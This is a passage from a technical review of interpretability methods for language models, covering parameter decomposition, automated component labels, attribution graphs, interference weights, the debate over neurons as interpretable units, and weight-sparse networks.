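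Their baseline of random parts is useful too, but it compares parts only with others from the same decomposition. For the numpy swap, researchers could try random read directions that are adjusted to respond to the two prompts as strongly as the real ones. If these also exchanged the answers with few side effects, the swap would be weak evidence for the decomposition. Comparing the decomposition with other methods would also help, but isn't always easy. When a reader asked whether a sparse autoencoder could have removed German equally well, Bushnaq replied that its directions don't belong to the model's weights. An adapter could use one of these directions to read or write, but training would still have to choose the other direction.

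Researchers also need to publish failed predictions. If Bushnaq had tested only German, English, French and Spanish, the edit would have appeared to confirm the component's label. The damage to Italian called that label into question.

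## What names and graphs of components leave out

An edit in the German experiment showed that a component's label was wrong, but few components are tested this way. Bushnaq and colleagues had a language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, label the 10,000 subcomponents most often active in their small language model. Most people who explore the decomposition will start from those labels. To conclude anything about what the network "knows", they also have to work out how the labelled parts are connected and which connections matter, and then assume the result holds beyond the inputs studied.

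### Names from examples

Gemini had to give each subcomponent a label of eight words. For each one, it received up to 30 passages, each centred on a token where the subcomponent's causal importance was above 0.1, with up to 20 tokens on either side. It also received the subcomponent's place in the model, how often the subcomponent was active, and tables of the tokens that tended to occur or be predicted at those positions.

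When the researchers read the examples themselves, they noticed things the labels had missed. Two query subcomponents in the second block are active mainly just after the first token of a text, which was easy to overlook because the prompt did not list positions. A subcomponent in the third block's MLP output matrix helps the model predict "her" after "The princess lost". It is often important when an object pronoun is about to follow, which its label did not mention. A value subcomponent labelled as specific to LaTeX formulas was sometimes weakly active outside them, on words such as "Appendix", "proof" and "Newton".

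A label can also sound more certain than it should. One attention output subcomponent in the second block is labeled "fires on names, citations, proper nouns and formatting tokens". When the researchers studied how the model closes brackets, this subcomponent seemed to be active on short stretches of text between an opening and a closing mark, but they could not tell which marks.

Single labels are especially unsuitable for subcomponents that seem to have one function when their reading is positive and another when it is negative. If v·x is 4, the subcomponent adds 4u to the output, and if v·x is −4, it adds −4u. Gemini's instructions included a warning about this. Which group of examples counts as positive is arbitrary, because reversing both u and v leaves the matrix unchanged, but the difference in sign between two groups is real. One value subcomponent got the label "distinguishes function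 words (positive) and content words (negative)". The examples alone can't show whether later layers use this as a single contrast or the subcomponent has two separate functions.

Automatic labels are useful because nobody has time to read the examples for 10,000 subcomponents. Bushnaq and colleagues reported the errors themselves, and their main accounts rest on examples, interactions and ablations as well as labels. But a label alone supports only a statement such as "in the sampled texts, the model usually needs this subcomponent on LaTeX formulas". It does not show that the subcomponent recognises formulas, because the subcomponent could be responding to something that accompanies them. The label also gives little information about what later layers do with the output.

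### What an odd-one-out score needs for comparison

A part can have a clear role and still fail the odd-one-out test. For example, the two query subcomponents that respond to position are active in texts on many subjects. Parts that aren't mechanisms can also pass the test, because the network's activations already group similar words together.

The usual baseline, a guessing rate of 20 per cent, does not account for this grouping. For a stricter baseline, researchers would pick random directions in the activations, collect the texts whose activations extend furthest along each one, and run the same test. If random directions scored 50 per cent and a method's parts scored 60 per cent, most of the margin over guessing would come from the activations rather than the decomposition.

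A trained network's parts can also be compared with those of an untrained network, whose weights are random. Each token still has its own embedding in the untrained network, so a method could find a part that responds to "it" there too. If the untrained network's parts scored as high, the score would not be evidence of anything the trained network had learned.

Bushnaq and colleagues compared their odd-one-out scores with guessing and with transcoders, which leaves both questions open. But they used a random baseline when they compared what different attention heads read. On their scale, identical heads score 1 and heads that read from entirely separate directions score 0. They calculated that two random heads of this size would score about 128/(768 + 128 + 1), or 0.14, and confirmed this by simulating 1,000 random pairs. Without this baseline, a reader might take a measured overlap of 0.14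 as a sign that two heads share a function.

A high odd-one-out score justifies saying that a part's clearest examples are recognisably alike. Researchers need to compare the trained network with the untrained one to show that training produced the likeness, and they need an ablation to show that the model depends on the part.

### From a graph to an algorithm

To show how parts work together on a prompt, Bushnaq and colleagues draw attribution graphs. Each node is a subcomponent at one position in the text, and each edge has a number for how strongly one subcomponent influences another. The attribution from a source s to a target t is

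attribution = (∂a_t/∂a_s)* × a_s × g_s,

where a is a subcomponent's activation and g is its causal importance. The derivative measures how much the target's activation changes when the source's activation changes slightly. The star means that the calculation blocks any influence that passes through a third subcomponent, so the edge measures only the direct effect.

Suppose the source has an activation of 4 and an importance of 1. Raising its activation by one unit directly raises the target's activation by 0.5. It also raises a third subcomponent's activation by 2, and each unit of that increase raises the target's activation by 0.25. The full derivative is therefore 0.5 + 2 × 0.25 = 1, but the attribution uses only the direct derivative, so it is 0.5 × 4 × 1 = 2. The graph shows the route through the third subcomponent as two separate edges.

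The attributions in these graphs measure the effects of small changes on one prompt. Suppose a neuron computes ReLU(a + b − 5), where a and b come from two subcomponents and both are 3. The output is 1, and its derivative with respect to each input is 1. Each subcomponent therefore has an attribution of 3 (its value times the derivative), but removing a lowers the output only from 1 to 0. A unit that computes a + b − 5 without the ReLU has the same output and attributions on this prompt, but removing a would lower its output to −2. The two units have identical graphs even though they compute different functions.

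An attribution graph shows how strongly each source influences its target but not the function that turns the sources into the target, so nobody can calculate a network's output from the graph alone. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that they have therefore not yet explained the computation itself.

In attention layers, gradients can make an important edge look negligible, as in the earlier softmax example. Bushnaq and colleagues expect attributions through a saturated head, whose attention is very close to 0 or 1, to be systematically too low.

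A strong edge can also have an uninteresting explanation. On the prompt "< u , v", one attention output subcomponent in the fourth block has very high attributions to many later nodes, and removing it essentially destroys the model's prediction of ">". Removing the layer's other output subcomponents only lowers the probability of ">" from 0.547 to 0.498. The researchers think the high-attribution subcomponent mainly sets the typical size of the activations, much as a bias would, and doubt that it does anything more complex.

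The graphs are still a good source of hypotheses. The two strongest positive edges to ">" came from MLP output subcomponents in the third and fourth blocks. Removing the first lowered the probability of ">" from 0.547 to 0.243, removing the second lowered it to 0.158, and removing both lowered it to 0.046. Other closing marks became more likely. These ablations confirm that the two parts matter, but not that this is the only way to divide up the computation, a distinction Lin and Liu draw between validation and identification.

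None of the queries in the bracket graph seemed to depend on the comma, so the researchers used a new input to check whether the model would already predict ">" after "u". It did, but with a probability of only 0.119. They suggest that the longer text makes the mathematical context clearer, but the graph doesn't show this.

To turn such graphs into algorithms, researchers would have to describe what happens at the nonlinear functions. This should be fairly easy for query, key, value and MLP input subcomponents, because their activations are almost exactly weighted sums of what earlier parts write. MLP output subcomponents are harder, because a nonlinear function lies between them and the MLP input subcomponents. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that unrelated circuits should rarely interact at the neurons, because the model would make mistakes if, for example, a circuit for adding months disturbed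 one that recalls where the Eiffel Tower is. Their rough measurements offer some support, but they found especially many interactions in the second block's MLP layer, which may mean that the decomposition of that layer is faulty.

A 2025 paper in the Transformer Circuits Thread, a series by Anthropic researchers, explains attention patterns through interactions between features and adds these interactions to attribution graphs. This makes the graphs more complete, but a single gradient edge still supports only a local claim about roughly how much slightly strengthening one part would directly strengthen another on that prompt.

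### Large weights that do nothing useful

Attribution graphs must be redrawn for every prompt. An alternative is to calculate connections from the weights alone, by taking the dot product of an earlier part's write direction and a later part's read direction. This dot product, called a virtual weight, is the same for every input.

Superposition makes virtual weights hard to interpret. In the five-feature pentagon, neighbouring features have a dot product of 0.31 even if nothing in the task connects them. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, call such a connection an interference weight if it is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. They looked for such weights in a one-layer transformer they trained on English text and code.

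The model has 2.9 million weights, a residual stream 256 numbers wide and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. The researchers fitted a transcoder with 4,096 features to its MLP layer, then calculated every virtual weight between tokens, positions, features and output scores. This gave about 331 million virtual weights, over 100 times the number of weights in the model.

For example, in the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", the model correctly predicts "E" after "IN". But the largest virtual weight from the token "IN" directly to the output raises the score of "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. Whenever this weight affects the prediction, it makes the prediction worse. The weight has little effect because other paths through the model lower the score of "utions".

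To separate such weights from useful ones, Turner and colleagues measured two properties. A weight's effectiveness is an estimate of how much the output probabilities would change, in KL divergence, if the weight were absent. For a virtual weight w that leads directly to the score of token j, it is

effectiveness = ½ w² × average of s² p_j(1 − p_j),

where s is the activation of the source and p_j is the probability of token j. Suppose a source is active at full strength (s = 1) on one token in a thousand. A weight of 2 to a token with a probability of 0.0001 has an effectiveness of about 0.0000002. A weight of 1 to a token with a probability of 0.2 has an effectiveness of 0.00008. The second weight is half as large but 400 times as effective.

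A weight's helpfulness is the average rise in the loss when researchers remove it. It is positive if the weight improves predictions and negative if it harms them. The most effective weights from "IN" were those to "T" and "E", in that order. The weight from "IN" to "utions" was about a thousand times less effective than these, and it was harmful.

Large weights were sometimes helpful. For a feature that responds to Chinese text, the largest weights led to pieces of Chinese characters. They were more misleading for a feature for line breaks in computer code. Its largest positive inputs came from positions in the text, but a second path through the attention layer almost exactly cancelled their variation. The weight from the line-break token itself was small. The important weights were negative ones from other whitespace tokens, which stopped the feature from responding to those tokens.

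Across the model, nearly all of the most effective virtual weights were helpful. In each of the six families, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one in the sample. Removing the least effective 70 per cent of all virtual weights raised the loss by only about 0.01. Removing 85 per cent raised it by 0.07 and still left about 50 million virtual weights, 17 times the number of weights in the original model.

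Interference is only part of what makes the weights hard to read. In a random sample of 7,765 virtual weights, 47.6 per cent were helpful on average. An estimated 2.4 per cent of the weights provided 90 per cent of the total benefit, but that would still be about 8 million weights. Turner and colleagues think that a different set of features might give a sparser description.

Their results also apply to parameter decomposition, because multiplying the directions of consecutive VPD or APD parts gives virtual weights with similar interference. The link strengths that Cao and colleagues calculated for ASPD include how much the earlier part writes when the later one is active. This discounts pairs that are never active together, but pairs that are can still have no useful effect on the output.

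Even an interference weight is a real part of the model's computation, as someone who reads circuits from weights could argue. Turner and colleagues agree, and say that large weights should be interpreted with caution but aren't inherently misleading. A large virtual weight shows that one part of the model can influence another. To call it a working connection, researchers also need to show that the two parts are active together and that the effect reaches the output and improves predictions.

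### From the tested case to the general one

An explanation that passes careful tests on one prompt may not hold for others. The six subcomponents that predict "her" after "The princess lost" give it a probability of 0.969 when random shares of the other subcomponents stay on. After "The lady lost", the same test gives 0.275. With only the six subcomponents on, the probability is 0.895 for both prompts, so this simpler test would have suggested that the explanation works equally well for both.

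Results also vary between models, as VPD's poor scores on Gemma-2-2B showed. Bushnaq and colleagues found cleaner components and graphs in a two-block model than in the four-block model, but the two-block model was trained on simple stories, a much narrower range of text. Small models may also use their parts for unusual purposes. A surprising number of subcomponents in the four-block model help to close brackets and quotations, perhaps because this is one of the few tasks simple enough for a model of that size to do well.

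VPD may be less accurate on new kinds of data. Bushnaq and colleagues measured its accuracy on text that was not used to train the decomposition but came from the same collection. A computation that the decomposed network rarely uses on this text could remain in the leftover part Δ, and the network that predicts causal importance might make more mistakes on unfamiliar inputs. Whether a weight is helpful also depends on the data. The weight from "IN" to "utions" is harmful because the two tokens never occur together in the training text, but it would be useful in a text where they did.

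A model's weights stay the same when its inputs change, whereas a transcoder is a separate network fitted to activations from particular data. Accounts based on weights may therefore carry over better to new kinds of text. But parameter decomposition also relies on training data to divide the weights into parts, so this needs testing. Researchers can run the model on a new kind of text using only the parts marked as needed, and measure how far its predictions move from the original model's. Until they do, a claim about the parts should name the model, the matrices and the kind of text it is based on.

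### Two sentences about one component

Query subcomponent 308, the part of the four-block model that responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems", shows how much the wording of a claim matters. An overstated description would be:

"The model understands when 'it' and 'there' are empty subjects, and it stores this knowledge in query subcomponent 308."

The detector is too crude for this claim, since it doesn't separate "it is unusual" from "it is mine", and it works only together with key subcomponents. The evidence justifies a narrower description:

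On text like its training data, query subcomponent 308 in this four-block model responds strongly to linking verbs, but the model's output usually depends on it only when a word such as "it" or "there" comes earlier. This is apparently because matching key subcomponents then direct attention from the verb to that word.

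## Whether neurons are already the right parts

Finding query subcomponent 308 required a decomposition trained on billions of tokens, but neurons can be identified without such a search. Each neuron in an MLP layer has its own column in the output matrix, which is its write direction, so splitting that matrix by column gives one rank-one part per neuron. These parts add up exactly to the matrix. Researchers developed sparse autoencoders, transcoders and parameter decompositions because they thought neurons were too tangled to serve as parts. In autumn 2026, several researchers argued that this was a mistake, at least for modern models.

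### Rereading the evidence for tangled neurons

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay published that October, Nick Cammarata re-examines a circuit that he and Chris Olah found in 2019 in InceptionV1, an image classifier. A car feature in the circuit seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons. They interpreted this as superposition, in which the network stored "car" in a combination of dog neurons so that later neurons could read it back. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination, and he knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

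Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata attributes this to weak tools and an architecture that made the later layers overflow. When he used newer architectural improvements without changing the model's size or training data, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. He reports that neurons in the smallest networks covered broader concepts, such as one neuron for all cars where a larger network had several for particular kinds. If networks used superposition when they ran out of neurons, the smallest ones should instead have mixed unrelated things most.

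These experiments suggest that much of the confusion in InceptionV1 was avoidable. They may also explain why *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found neurons less informative than the main directions of variation in AlexNet, an even older image classifier. They are weaker evidence about language models, which have far more to represent.

The LessWrong post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that superposition also isn't proven when a neuron responds to unrelated features. Suppose a layer with two neurons represents one feature along (1, 1) and another along (1, −1). Both neurons respond to both features, but the two features fit in two dimensions without interfering. Cammarata could therefore be right about superposition even if neurons are the wrong parts.

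For language models, he counts the positive and negative activations of each neuron separately and calls them poles. Many current models use gated neurons, which compute two values from the input x, g = w_gate·x and u = w_up·x. The neuron's activation is SiLU(g) × u, where SiLU is a smooth variant of ReLU. If g is 4 and u is 3, the activation is about 11.8. If u is −3 instead, the activation is about −11.8, and the neuron subtracts its write direction from the residual stream instead of adding it. If g is −4, the activation is close to zero for either value of u.

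In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent of poles have one main job and another 7 per cent have two related ones. He attributes most of the remaining confusion to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron picks up new jobs during training that extend its original one. For example, a neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

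An automated study that Cammarata started at OpenAI in 2023 found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable. The tools, the models and the standard of judgement have changed since, so comparing that figure with the 90 per cent doesn't show how much more interpretable the networks themselves have become. Cammarata also warns that the 90 per cent depends on how many weak activations one counts and what one regards as a single job.

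### Sparse, describable and predictable

His Goodfire colleagues Tigges, Kowal and others (2026) tested the idea more systematically on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. In this mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each token to a few of many groups of neurons, called experts. When the researchers kept the strongest 7.8 per cent of the expert neurons' activations for each token and set the rest to zero, the loss rose by 2.9 per cent.

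They then traced which earlier neurons drive a neuron and which later ones use its output, and grouped similar cases into modes. Most neurons had a single mode, or one that mattered far more than the others. A neuron for Colorado, for instance, had a rare second mode for tornadoes. Grouping cases by these connections can match inputs that look unrelated but involve the same computation, which comparing texts could miss.

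AI agents ran experiments on the neurons and wrote short descriptions of them. Using a description, another model could:

- tell with 95 per cent accuracy whether the neuron would be active in a passage, compared with random text
- simulate the neuron's strong activations token by token, which repaired 73 per cent of the repairable damage from removing it
- write text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens

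Random text is an easy comparison because even a description as vague as "American places" would usually distinguish passages about Colorado from random ones. The simulation is a harder test because it has to match the neuron's activation strength at each token. If removing a neuron raised the loss by 0.010 and an ideal simulation could undo 0.008 of that, a score of 73 per cent would mean undoing about 0.006. Both the simulation and the pruning result concern strong activations, so the descriptions may give little information about weak ones.

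### What a neuron adds to the output

Most older labels describe when a neuron is active. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what a neuron contributes to the model's output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active in a prompt about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and in another about who wrote the Gospel of John. The prompts have little in common, but in both the neuron makes "John" more likely, which its automatically generated label doesn't mention.

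To find such contributions, they translated each neuron's write direction into tokens with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. A Jacobian is a table of how much later values change when earlier ones change slightly. The lens averages Jacobians over many token positions to get one matrix per layer (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026, *Circuits Updates*). It therefore includes the average effect of later layers on a write direction. Multiplying the direction directly by the unembedding matrix, as Millidge and Black did with singular vectors, leaves that effect out.

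Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or less of the cases they sampled. They tested their interpretations by switching neurons off. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model.

Here "at once" means in a single activation. A neuron whose write direction lay halfway between "John" and "tax" would add both whenever it was active, but such neurons appear to be rare. A neuron would not count if it added one concept when positive and an unrelated one when negative, or if it added the same concept in unrelated contexts. The figure is therefore consistent with older findings that neurons respond to unrelated inputs. It also depends on the lens, and Ayonrinde and Lindsey report that very noisy gradients at some positions corrupt the average.

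Shone and Dunlap (2026) put neurons to practical use in a companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. Selected neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Adding the neurons' write directions to the residual stream steered models about as well as trained methods. Neurons are therefore useful without extra training, though an effective edit doesn't prove that the model normally uses the edited part to produce the behaviour.

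### What single neurons leave out

Neurons exist only in the MLP layers, so even explaining every neuron would leave attention unexplained. In the small language model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed, a third of the weights in the 24 matrices belong to attention. Some of its attention computations, such as looking at the previous token, are also spread across several heads.

Within the MLP layers, a group of neurons may represent a concept together. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2025) decomposes MLP activations into such groups and finds that the same neurons contribute to several features. The groups were about as interpretable as sparse autoencoder units and better for steering. Similarly, Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although most of those neurons represent something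 related to the fact. A researcher can interpret the individual neurons, but still has to work out how they combine to produce an answer.

The most direct comparison is *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026), which examined 13 published transcoders and found that many of their units were near copies of single neurons, with similar read and write directions. In late layers of the Gemma 3 models, these copies made up 6 to 37 per cent of the units but 58 to 83 per cent of the activations. They were much rarer in early layers.

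The copies were also more reproducible than the other units. The researchers trained transcoders of different sizes on one layer of Gemma 3 4B, with two random starts each. At every size, about nine in ten copies reappeared in the other run. Of the units that weren't copies, about 9 per cent reappeared in transcoders with 32,000 units and 1 per cent in those with a million. But the largest transcoder had so many of these other units that they made up just over half of everything that reappeared, around 11,500 units. Neurons therefore don't account for all the stable structure that transcoders find.

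Shabalin and Piotrowski also kept only the strongest neurons in the MLP layers. After they trained a linear map to correct the output, the model's predictions stayed closer to the original than with transcoders, even though the layer's activations were less accurate. They conclude that some of what transcoders reproduce doesn't matter to the model's behaviour. The comparison is biased towards neurons, because they trained the correction partly on the model's predictions. Transcoders gained a similar advantage over VPD when Bushnaq and colleagues trained the transcoders on the final output.

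Neurons did worse on narrow concepts and weak activations. The researchers looked for detectors of 1,500 two-word phrases. For 75.6 per cent of the phrases, the best transcoder unit was active on the phrase in the text that activated it most. For neurons, the figure was close to zero, although it reached 20.1 per cent in a mixture-of-experts model with many more neurons. Neurons were about as interpretable as transcoder units at their strongest activations, but noticeably less interpretable across their whole range of activations.

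### How many neurons a prediction needs

The pruning result from Tigges and colleagues comes from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a LessWrong post, repeated the test on 23 open models. It measured how many neurons each model must keep per token for the loss to rise by no more than 2.9 per cent. The table shows the results for the four families of dense models, which have no experts.

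| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 |

The share of neurons needed fell with model size, from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent in Gemma 3, but the number rose because larger models have many more neurons. A defender of neurons could reply that larger models do more on each token, and that needing many parts doesn't make any of them unreadable. Narrow behaviours may also need far fewer neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that about 100 neurons are enough to control whether a verb agrees with its subject. Still, an account of one complete prediction that lists 286,000 neurons is too long for anyone to read.

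The original figure also leaves out one expert that processes every token. With that expert included, the model that Tigges and colleagues tested keeps about 18 per cent of its active neurons under their rule. In two other mixture-of-experts models, the neurons looked selective partly because the router had already sorted the tokens. When inneratom-ai sorted the tokens with an ordinary clustering method instead, the neurons looked almost as selective. This may not hold for the model Tigges and colleagues tested, because its routing depends less on the token itself.

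Another objection concerns the choice of text. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) argues that explanations matter most where a model's behaviour is surprising, and asks for tests on gibberish, jailbreaks, odd tokens and patterns that the model must learn from the prompt. The post's proposed standard is that an explanation should predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does. The objection applies equally to learned decompositions, which depend on data for both training and evaluation.

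### Training networks with mostly zero weights

A third option is to train a network whose own parts are easier to read. Gao and colleagues did this by setting all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero after every training step. They gradually reduced the number of weights they kept. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is non-zero, so each neuron connects to very few others. Circuits for their 20 Python tasks were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with the same training loss.

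In the circuit that closes strings, one neuron detects quotation marks and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string. Together, the two neurons and the two attention channels have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, nine of which belong to this circuit.

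Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. A head averages an "open bracket" signal over the text so far, and a later head detects whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 100 tokens they give only 0.02. The researchers predicted that long lists would therefore cause the model to make errors, and they did, even in the complete network. Similarly capable dense models made the same mistake. Because this prediction went beyond the examples used to find the circuit, it is stronger support than a good score on the original task. However, a replication has raised doubts about whether such pruned circuits reflect how the models work.

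Gao and colleagues call these sparse models extremely inefficient to train and run, and think they are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. At a fixed size, setting more weights to zero makes a model easier to interpret but less capable. Larger models improve this trade-off, but the researchers struggled to go beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights without losing interpretability. They also trained sparse models alongside existing dense ones, with linear maps that translate activations between the two at each layer. These results are preliminary. Like a transcoder, the sparse model is a separate network that may not compute things the way the dense model does.

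In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (July 2026), Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim asked whether single weights in such models have a role that can be described. They set one weight to zero, found the tokens where predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short rule for when the weight matters. To test the rule, they restored the weight only where the rule applied, then only where it didn't.

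Suppose removing a weight raises the loss by 0.010. If restoring it only where the rule applies leaves a rise of 0.002, that recovers 80 per cent of the effect. If restoring it everywhere else instead leaves a rise of 0.009, that recovers 10 per cent. The rule passes because the first figure must be at least 75 per cent and the second at most 25 per cent. A rule that applies to more than half of all positions fails automatically.

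| Model | Weights that pass on the original text | Weights that pass reliably on new text |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse model trained on Python | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse model trained on stories | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Dense model trained on stories | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages cover only non-zero weights. The two story models give the fairest comparison because they have the same architecture and training text, and the gap between them is large. But even in the best model, 85 per cent of the non-zero weights have no reliable rule. A rule also describes when a weight matters without explaining what it contributes. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim chose raw weights partly because a learned decomposition may reflect its own training objective instead of the model's computation. But almost none of the individual weights in dense models passed, which is a reason to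 look for other parts in those models.

### Disputed facts and choices of unit

Some of the disagreement is about what counts as one part. If 30 readable neurons together recall a fact, one researcher can treat each neuron as a part and another the whole group as one mechanism, without disagreeing about how the network works. Similarly, the John neuron has two jobs if we count the contexts that activate it, but only one if we count what it adds. The right choice depends on whether someone wants to monitor an input, edit an output or describe a whole computation briefly.

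The factual dispute is whether networks store information in combinations of neurons that later layers read as a unit, and that the neurons' separate roles don't explain. Cammarata says this doesn't happen in the famous car circuit and doubts that it is common. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, like most work on learned features, starts from the view that each neuron contributes to several features, depending on the context.

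Researchers could test this on the transcoder units that reappear between runs but don't match any neuron. For each unit, they would change the activations of its neurons together in the unit's proportions and, in a second test, change them by the same amounts with the signs shuffled. They would predict both results beforehand from the descriptions of the individual neurons. If only the unit's combination produced the expected behaviour, and the descriptions failed to predict this, the network would be using something missing from a list of neurons. If the descriptions predicted both results, the combination would add nothing to them.

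Researchers could choose between neurons and VPD subcomponents by comparing them in the MLP layers of the same model, at equal accuracy and with the same random and adversarial ablations of the parts left out. Tigges and colleagues set all the weak activations to zero together. A neuron-based account might need many more neurons to stay accurate if those activations were ablated in other combinations. A fair comparison of how long each account is would count the weights in the parts it keeps, because an MLP subcomponent in the four-block model has two and a half times as many weights as a neuron.
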